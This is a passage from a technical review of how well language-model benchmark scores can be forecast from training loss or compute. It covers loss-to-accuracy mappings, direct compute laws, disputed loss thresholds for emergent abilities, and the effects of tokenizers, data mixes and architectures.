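| Noisy | Rise, but vary greatly around the trend |
| Trendless | Stay flat, or vary too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | Stay flat, rise abruptly, then level off |

Only 18 of the 46 benchmarks (39%) were in the predictable group, and the other 28 were in the remaining five groups. For the predictable benchmarks, accuracy plotted against exp(−γL) is close to a straight line, as the exponential law requires.

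Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots by judgement rather than by a numerical cut-off, to keep the result from depending on one formula. Other researchers might move a few borderline cases. The figure also depends on the models, none of which had more than 6.9 billion parameters. MMLU scores near chance don't show that MMLU is unpredictable, since larger models' scores might well follow a clean curve. A benchmark where scores fall as the loss improves is a more serious problem, because the mapping learned from small models wrongly predicts that larger ones will score lower.

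Scores in the breakthrough group stay flat, rise steeply, then flatten again. A logistic curve fits this pattern very well once all three parts are visible, but Lourie and colleagues consider it difficult to extrapolate. Whether such jumps mark a real loss threshold is a separate dispute.

The same benchmark can also behave differently in another laboratory. Ian Magnusson and colleagues had trained their own models on some of the same text, so Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 of those checkpoints, which had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and compared the ten benchmarks that both groups had used. Three of them showed clearly different trends:

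- On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in Gadre's results and rose cleanly in Magnusson's. Gadre's testing software offered fewer answer options per question.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, because their losses covered too narrow a range. Gadre's covered a wider range, and the trend was visible.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both, but the shape and the noise differed a lot.

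The BoolQ result matters when the mapping is built from a single run's checkpoints. Loss changes slowly late in a run, so checkpoints from that period cover only a narrow range of losses and may not show a real relationship between loss and benchmark score.

The choice of held-out text also affects the mapping. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lay on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared to score much better at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change of held-out text reversed which training set looked better. Loss on code is a poor guide to how well a model understands everyday English, so a forecaster has to choose held-out text that suits the benchmark.

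Mistakes in the testing software can also spoil a curve. Lourie and colleagues excluded the SIQA benchmark because the version Gadre's group used contained incorrect answers.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues, a group at Apple, left out the loss altogether. Their formula goes straight from training compute C to accuracy Q:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula applies to models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, which was 20 in the main experiments. It has the form of a loss scaling law without the floor, which the researchers left out because a model with unlimited compute should in principle reach an accuracy of 1. They also give a variant with a lower maximum accuracy for benchmarks that contain faulty questions.

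For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

They estimated the guessing level by training ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores.

A model that scores 47.5% on a four-option test has a rescaled accuracy of 0.30, and −ln 0.30 is 1.20. If α is 0.25, ten times the compute multiplies 1.20 by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, which gives 0.68. The rescaled accuracy is then 0.51 and the score is 63%. Another factor of ten raises the score to 76%, and a third raises it to 86%. Cutting the original compute tenfold lowers the score to 34%, and a second tenfold cut lowers it to 27%. The formula therefore produces the same S shape as the logistic curve, with two constants instead of four.

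To test the formula, the group ran 130 training experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters, using up to 350 billion tokens of text. Three quarters of the text came from web pages, 15% was code and 10% was mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. They dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too erratic.

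| Benchmark | Content | Average error in points | Error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP | Programming problems | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.7 | 5.1% |
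| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |

The average error was 2.0 points. The error on LBPP was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the models' score because they solved so few of its problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-step method on their own models, with the same cut-off between fitting and testing. For the second step they tried a straight line and a logistic curve.

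| Method | Average error in points | Error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct law with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The direct power law's error is lower here than the 2.0 points in the twelve-benchmark test, so the two sets of averages are not comparable. Within this comparison, the two-step forecasts were about three times as far off as the direct ones. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted loss that the second step amplifies. Consistent with this, logistic curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy when they used measured losses instead of predicted ones. They also write that the two-step fits often matched the training runs better than the direct ones but extrapolated worse, as happened on ARC-Challenge. On average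 over the benchmarks, however, the direct laws both matched the training runs better and extrapolated better.

The simple law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so the group also fitted a version with a separate term for each:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They tested this one on all runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and on every run with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments. The average error was 1.8 points. For programming tests, they added the number of attempts k that the model gets at each problem:

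ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

Q is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The last term accounts for extra attempts helping larger models more. On HumanEval, this law had an average error of 2.8 points for runs and numbers of attempts outside the fitted range.

These results weaken the conclusion that benchmark scores are usually unpredictable, but they don't overturn it. Krajewski and colleagues studied twelve popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues studied 46, some of them obscure, on smaller models. Krajewski's group found extrapolation reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. They tested one training recipe and no mixture-of-experts models, and they reported average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals. A developer therefore could not use the law as it stands to estimate how likely a model is to exceed a dangerous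 score.

The direct law also can't update its forecast during a run, because its only input is compute, which the developer fixed before the run began. If the loss is lower than planned, only a method that uses the loss can take account of it. A forecaster can't simply add the run's own checkpoints to the direct fit, because a model due to finish at 20 tokens per parameter has trained on only 5 a quarter of the way through, and its learning rate has not yet come down.

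### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin used a two-step method to forecast its Delphi models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The first step uses compute to predict what Marin calls soft metrics. For multiple-choice tests, the soft metric is the log-probability the model gives to each option, and for tests with written answers it is the bits per byte. The second step uses a logistic curve to turn the soft metric into the ordinary score, such as the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly.

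Soft metrics can show progress that the score doesn't. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.10 to 0.24, while a wrong option stays at 0.40. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on the right answer drops from 2.30 to 1.43. Marin reports that below about 10²¹ FLOP, its models' ordinary scores stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

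This makes the ladder unsuitable for fitting the second step. The runs behind Delphi's loss forecast used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, so nearly all of them would have fallen on the flat part of the curve. Marin instead fitted the logistic curve to models from outside the Delphi suite. The forecast therefore assumes that a Delphi model would score the same as an outside model with the same soft metric value, even though the two may differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture.

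Marin's model card for the largest Delphi model doesn't report errors for these benchmark forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues' errors of 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K are only a rough guide, because their largest test run was 6.7 times the size of the largest run in their fit, while Marin's forecast was for a run about 300 times the size of the largest in its fit.

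## Do abilities appear only when loss falls below a threshold?

On the benchmarks that Lourie and colleagues classed as breakthrough, a run can go a long time without a checkpoint scoring above chance, which leaves a loss-to-accuracy mapping with nothing to fit. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and larger models have them, and concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

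Du and colleagues measured progress by pretraining loss instead of model size, because loss shows more directly how much a model has learned. They concluded that some abilities appear only in models whose loss is below a certain threshold.

### One curve for every model size

The researchers trained 31 models with the same text, tokenizer and design. Four fifths of the text was English and the rest was Chinese. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

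They tested the checkpoints of the three long runs on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese, covering trivia, everyday events, reading comprehension, what pronouns refer to, exam questions and mathematical word problems. They plotted each checkpoint's score against its training loss. This loss should be close to a held-out loss, though noisier, because 93.4% of the documents appeared only once in training.

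When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the three models followed a single curve on each benchmark. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, checkpoints of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA. The 28 smaller models largely fell on the same curves. When the researchers plotted scores against compute instead, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

They also calculated two correlations between loss and score for each benchmark. The Spearman correlation measures how consistently scores rise as the loss falls, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. For both, −1 is a perfect match.

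| Benchmark | Content | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| CLUEWSC | Pronouns, in Chinese | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions, in Chinese | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |
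| GSM8K-Chinese | The same, translated | −0.948 | −0.829 |

To see whether the result held for other developers' models, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the graphs in Meta's paper on its LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of those points also fell on one curve. However, while the largest model's loss was above 1.8, it scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. These points came from the first 10% of its training. The researchers suggest that Meta may have smoothed its graphs, which would distort the earliest points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this. Their explanation is plausible, but the exception falls in the part of training that matters most for early forecasts.

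### The threshold at 2.2

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of word problems, all three large models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models, none of which trained on more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these four. Du and colleagues think these four benchmarks behave differently because they are harder. RACE, like MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but each RACE question is about an article included in the prompt.

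They turn the observation into a definition, in which η is the threshold and the score is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss L falls. The formula does not require a jump at η, and in the experiment the scores changed slope there but did not jump.

The definition and a scaling law together reproduce what Wei and colleagues saw. Suppose a model with N billion parameters, trained on a fixed amount of text, has a loss of 1.8 + (0.1/N)^0.3. Models with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters then have losses of 2.42, 2.30, 2.21 and 2.13. If the threshold is 2.2, the three smaller models score at chance and the ability first appears at 4 billion parameters, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow.

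The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence for the shared curve, and it comes from one project's models. Du and colleagues also examined Pythia, an open family of models, but even its largest model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's curves for those tests. The researchers did find similar turning points in their own models on three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. They give no margin of error for the figure of 2.2.

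GSM8K's Spearman correlation in the table is −0.975, about the same as RACE's. A correlation that strong would be surprising if GSM8K scores were flat apart from noise at losses above 2.2, unless few of the checkpoints had losses in that range. The scores may have been rising by fractions of a point, too little to see on a graph.

### Do the scoring rules create the jumps?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it earns all-or-nothing credit for a five-token answer with probability p⁵. A partial-credit rule instead counts the wrong tokens, which number 5 × (1 − p) on average.

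| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in a straight line, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.3, a model that answers 100 questions has a 78% chance of getting none right, in which case it appears to have no ability.

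Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped between the smaller models and the largest. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they switched from one of those rules to the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the options.

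Berti and colleagues think this case is weaker than it seems. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, the edit distance counts one wrong token, although the answer is off by 7,000. The graph with more test questions has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They also point out that Wei and colleagues had found four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, where scores jumped even with partial credit. The GPT-3 evidence can't show how sharp the change was, because the second-largest model had 6.7 billion parameters and the largest had 175 billion.

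Du and colleagues replied by rescoring their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is

Σ (y − ŷ)², summed over the options

where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, ŷ is the probability the model gave that option, and lower is better. Both measures improved once the loss was below the threshold. But the Brier score also improved above it, which looks like the steady progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted.

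A model can make that early improvement without gaining any knowledge. The correct answers in MMLU and C-Eval are spread evenly over the letters A to D, so a model that gives the letters fixed probabilities q, whatever the question, has an average Brier score of 0.5 + Σq². A model that always answers A scores 1.5, and one that gives every letter 0.25 scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by losing its preference for one letter. For this reason, Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models reached such scores only when their loss was below the threshold.

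The probability a model gives the correct option is the cleaner test. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, this probability averages 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, whichever letter it favours. It is also continuous and shows the same turning point, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the threshold on these two exam benchmarks. The researchers did not rescore the two sets of word problems, so the reply doesn't settle the matter there. The argument about p⁵ applies best to tests like GSM8K, which asks for a worked solution whose final answer must match exactly.

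The two sides also disagree about what the BIG-Bench results show. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's group divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four LaMDA tasks, only the largest model did better than guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was again an improvement in guessing.

Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found that the loss on the correct option alone falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues object that the loss on the wrong options falls too, and that the two losses separate only late in training. For instance, a model that has only learned to answer with a letter gives all four letters more probability. This matters for Marin's soft-metric forecasts, because a smooth curve for the correct option doesn't show when the model will start to prefer it to the others.

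### What a threshold does to a forecast

Suppose a run's checkpoints have losses of 2.50, 2.40, 2.32 and 2.26, and score 25.2%, 24.7%, 25.3% and 24.9% on MMLU. With 14,042 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 0.4 points, so all four scores reflect the same underlying accuracy. A line fitted to them predicts about 25% at any future loss. Testing more checkpoints or using more questions would only make that 25% estimate more precise.

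A forecaster can get around this with an earlier model that has already crossed the threshold. Because Du and colleagues found one curve for models of all sizes, this earlier model can be small, as long as it trained for long enough on the same text. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP by the standard rule, an eighteenth of the compute used for their 32-billion-parameter model, and its performance began to improve at the same loss. The forecaster then only needs to predict whether the large run will get below that loss.

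A small model can show only the thresholds above its final loss. If the large run will reach a lower loss than any earlier model on that text, there is no record of what happens at those lower losses. Developers training their most capable model are usually in this situation, and it is where a surprise would matter most. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that new turning points exist at larger scales, but their results give no way to rule them out.

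The learning-rate cooldown makes it more likely that an ability will appear late in training. If an ability requires a loss below 2.2, a model with a loss of 2.27 at a constant learning rate could perform at chance for the first four fifths of the run, then gain the ability in the last fifth if the cooldown lowers its loss by about as much as in Yano and colleagues' runs. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should test a cooled copy of the checkpoint, because the checkpoint's own loss may still be above the threshold.

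### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden change

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which both sides of the dispute could be partly right. A language model learns many separate skills, and skill i is needed with frequency pᵢ. The average loss is roughly the total frequency of the skills it still lacks:

loss ≈ Σ pᵢ, summed over the skills not yet learned

If a few skills are common and most are rare, and the model learns the common ones first, the loss falls smoothly while each rare ability appears suddenly. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0003 nats. That is less than the 0.001 change Luo and colleagues saw when they repeated a run with a different random seed. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) makes the same point, citing earlier work in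 which many abrupt transitions added up to a smooth curve.

This also suggests why a loss threshold might exist. If every model learned its abilities in the same order, the loss would show how far through that order a model had got, and each ability would appear at a particular loss regardless of the model's size. These thresholds would not hold for models that learned in a different order.

### Abilities that keep to one loss

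Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Their models had only a few million parameters and learned to predict sequences of five-number vectors. Within a sequence, a fixed rule determines each vector from the previous one. The researchers cut several sequences into pieces, mixed the pieces together and put a label before each piece to identify its sequence. When a label comes up again, the model has to recall the right sequence and continue from where it stopped.

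A model needs the label to predict the first vector after a returning label, but it can predict the second without the label because the first vector identifies the sequence. The models learned to predict the second vector earlier and the first one late and abruptly. Daniels and colleagues scored all predictions by squared error, which is continuous, and by that measure the models' ability to predict the opening sequence improved gradually. So some abilities appear abruptly even when the scoring gives partial credit.

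Larger models learned both skills after fewer training examples, but all four model sizes learned each skill at nearly the same held-out loss. They began to predict the first vector at a loss of about 0.065 and the second at slightly more than 0.1. (These losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with 2.2 nats.) The agreement between sizes is approximate, since in one comparison the smallest model learned to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a difference of nearly a third.

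The same group tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on English-to-Spanish translation. Each prompt contained two examples, labeled "X:" and "Y:" instead of with the languages' names. The model did badly on the first token of the translation until about step 50,000 and then improved sharply. When the labels were the languages' names, its performance on the first token caught up with its performance on the second. The earlier checkpoints could evidently translate but couldn't infer the task from two examples. A checkpoint that scores at chance may have an ability that a different prompt would reveal, so a tester looking for dangerous abilities should try several prompts before concluding that a checkpoint lacks one.

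### Abilities that move against the loss

The definition of a threshold assumes that a score never gets worse as the loss falls. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a language task that violates this assumption. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". It is correct if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing earns 50%.

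Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all got the name right about 50% of the time at first, then much less often, and finally almost 100% of the time. The smallest model reached its low of 31.7% at step 2,000, but its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first 2,000 steps would have predicted that the finished model would nearly always get the name wrong.

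Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Some heads learn early to copy a name that has appeared before, which favours "John" because it appears twice. A head that lowers the probability of the repeated name develops later. When they put the finished version of that head into the early checkpoint, doing so produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the models made by the end of training.

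The dip recurred in all nine further runs examined, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights, and its low point averaged 27.7%. A forecaster who has a finished small model to compare with therefore has less reason to worry about it. The dip also came within the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, so neither name was a likely continuation. The result shows that a falling loss doesn't guarantee progress on every task, but it doesn't show that large dips happen late in long runs.

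### Chance

Random differences between runs are a further problem for a single threshold. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten Pythia runs with different starting weights at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. When the models had to continue a repeated string of digits, the probability of the right digit stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different step in each run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

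When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. Their main tests used one prompt per task, so the exact steps may not carry over to a benchmark with thousands of questions. Still, runs that differ only in their random starting weights usually have almost the same loss, so loss alone probably can't determine when a run learns such a task.

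*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition, even those of the same size, split into two groups, one that can handle longer sums and one that can't. The researchers could make the same ability look sudden or smooth by choosing which seed to plot. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of runs that succeed rises smoothly with scale, and the split remains when the researchers measure loss on the answers instead of accuracy. A forecast of such an ability would have to be a probability, and estimating one takes many runs, which nobody can afford at the largest sizes.

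An abrupt change can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) is about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". These heads form suddenly during training. A formula based on the batch size and the length of text the model processes at once closely predicted how many training tokens the model needs before they form. In a check on six combinations of these two settings, the formula worked for each of three random seeds. But the researchers could fit it only because they knew which change to look for and had watched it happen in other runs.

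## Does the relation between loss and ability carry over to another tokenizer, data mix or architecture?

The curves in the last two sections relate loss to scores for similar models. Du and colleagues found that a single curve fit every model size, but their models had the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. Forecasters rarely have so many matching models. The finished models they can use are usually older, and the new run often has a different tokenizer, data mix or architecture, so even a perfect forecast of its final loss can lead to a wrong prediction of its score.

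### Tokenizers

Suppose an old model has a loss of 2.40 nats per token and its tokens cover 4.8 bytes on average. A new model has a loss of 2.10 on the same text, with tokens of 4.0 bytes. In bits per byte, the losses are:

old model: 2.40 ÷ (4.8 × 0.693) = 0.721

new model: 2.10 ÷ (4.0 × 0.693) = 0.757

The new model has a lower loss per token but predicts the text worse. On a 4,800-byte document, the old model makes 1,000 predictions with a total loss of 2,400 nats, or 2.40 per token, while the new one makes 1,200 easier predictions with a total loss of 2,520 nats, or 2.10 per token. On the example logistic curve used earlier, a loss of 2.40 corresponds to a score of 43.8% and a loss of 2.10 to 68.6%, so a forecast based on loss per token would rise by 25 points for a model that is slightly worse.

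Bits per byte corrects the unit but leaves other differences in place. Models still have to be compared on the same text, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Tamil one. The loss also counts only the split that the tokenizer produces. If the tokenizer encodes "Paris" as a single token, the loss ignores any probability the model gives to "Par" followed by "is". Bits per byte also doesn't show how a tokenizer splits a benchmark's questions, such as whether a four-digit number is one token or four.

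*TokSuite* (2025) compares models that differ in their tokenizers. The models reached similar values of what the paper calls bits per byte, and it attributes the differences in their benchmark results to the tokenizers. However, its measure divides the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, not by the length of the text in bytes. If the two tokenizers in the example had vocabularies of the same size, this measure would still rank the new model first. Some of the differences in ability may therefore come from how well the models predict text.

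*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports benchmark scores for 15 tokenizers. The model with the tokenizer labelled WP scored highest on a test of analogies (65.2%) and a test of grammar (83.7%). It scored lowest on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with 9.9% against 18.7% for the next worst. If a single loss determined all three scores, the same model wouldn't rank first on two tests and last by such a margin on the third, so changing the unit of loss could not make it predict all three. BIG-Bench Hard may be sensitive to exactly how a model writes its answers, which depends partly on the tokenizer.

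*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found something similar in models that generate images. The loss on images given text tracked image quality among models with the same type of image tokenizer, but not across types. The loss on text given images did track image quality across types, possibly because this loss is averaged over text tokens, so changing the image tokenizer doesn't change its unit.

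### Predicting one loss from another

Changing the data mix raises a different problem, because the model learns different things. To study this, researchers compare a model's loss on one text with a loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed this formula:

L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. In ordinary scaling laws, each loss falls towards its floor as a power of compute C, so L₀ − E₀ = a·C^(−α₀) and L₁ − E₁ = b·C^(−α₁). Solving the first equation for C and substituting into the second gives the formula, with κ = α₁/α₀ and K = b·a^(−κ). If κ is above 1, the second loss approaches its floor faster than the first.

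For example, let L₀ be the loss on web pages, with a floor of 1.8, and L₁ the loss on code, with a floor of 1.0. If K is 1.2 and κ is 0.8, a web loss of 2.3 corresponds to a code loss of 1.69. When the web loss falls to 2.1, the code loss falls to 1.46.

Researchers can use the formula in three ways:

- **Train-to-train** compares two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets, each by its loss on its own data.
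- **Train-to-test** compares one model's loss on its training data with its loss on something else, such as the correct answers to a benchmark.
- **Test-to-test** compares the benchmark losses of two models trained on different datasets.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from educational web pages to pure code. The 528 models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and every run completed a cosine schedule. The researchers then checked the fitted curves against six models with 3.3 billion parameters, each trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. They report that the curves extrapolated well, although the test-to-test results were noisier than the others.

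The train-to-train version is useful to a developer who has a scaling law for old data and wants one for new data. With as few as eight models trained on the new data, translating the old law gave substantially better predictions than fitting a new law from scratch. The translation needs a slightly different scaling law from the usual one:

loss = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Raising the part above the floor to the power κ only changes the outer exponent from β to βκ, and multiplying it by K only rescales A and B, so the law keeps the same form. The usual law adds two separate fractions, and raising their sum to a power does not generally give another sum of two such fractions.

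### Which changes move the curve

A forecaster also needs to know when a train-to-test curve fitted to old models will hold for a new one. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models still lay on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own runs and other groups' published models. On benchmarks, they measured loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy.

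Changing the training text moved the curve relating loss to ability a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile dataset moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to one of 128,000, made only a minor difference with losses measured in bits per byte. Model size, the length of text the model processes at once, weight decay, the learning rate and its schedule (cosine or WSD) made hardly any difference.

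Their most drastic change of architecture was from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state-space model, which carries forward a compressed summary of the text instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. These are the losses of models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on five benchmarks' answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
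|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages, and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58. On the MMLU answers, their losses differ by 3.09 nats, so the FineWeb-Edu model gives a typical correct answer token about 22 times as much probability as the C4 model does. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text, but they do much worse on the answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

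Changing the architecture affects the relation less than changing the data does, but the match is still far from exact. Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but on the answers to ARC-Easy, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. A forecaster trying to predict one benchmark within a few points could not ignore that gap of 0.46.

Marin's benchmark forecasts for Delphi start from compute instead of the loss on general text, so they avoid the step that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found most sensitive to data. Marin took the relation between answer loss and accuracy from outside models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test whether that relation is the same for models trained on different text.

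### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that models trained on the same data to similar training losses perform similarly on benchmarks, even if the rest of their recipes differ. Lourie and colleagues named this the perplexity-capability correspondence and built their method for small-scale experiments on it. If this is true, a developer can compare two architectures by the compute each needs to reach a given loss, without predicting benchmark scores. This works even if the relation between loss and score is noisy or changes direction, as long as both architectures follow the same curve.

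Lourie's group tested the claim with pre-norm and post-norm transformers and with randomly chosen designs of 2 to 48 layers. When they plotted accuracy against loss, all the models followed the same trend. Only tasks on which small models beat guessing can test the claim, because models that all score at chance have the same accuracy whatever their loss, so the group chose tasks such as ARC-Easy. The random designs had at most 134 million parameters, so the experiment provides no evidence about abilities that appear only in much larger models.

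Other results don't fit the claim so well. Yano and colleagues' larger constant-rate model did better on multiple-choice benchmarks than a cosine model with a lower loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only schedules that lower the learning rate at the end. They also name two possible exceptions. Some published models did not fall on the curve, perhaps because they use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them (weight tying). An earlier study also found a markedly different relation between perplexity and accuracy in a model that gains layers during training.

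*Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) seems to provide a clearer counterexample. The researchers continued training one base model in seven versions, each with a different set of added tokens for protein structures. The final losses on general text ranged only from 2.1663 to 2.1695, but accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, differed by up to 3.7 points.

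Chance could explain much of that difference, because the test used only a sample of the 12,032 questions. If the sample had 1,000 questions and each model got about 40% right, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points. The scores of seven equally good models with independent errors would then typically span about 4 points. The researchers call the result an observation, not a finding, and say the full benchmark is needed to settle it.

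The same study found a larger change that did not show up in the loss, which measured how well the models fitted the text in the training mix. Before the extra training, the base model wrote an average of 661 tokens of reasoning per question. Afterwards, all seven versions wrote about half as much, between 331 and 379 tokens.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

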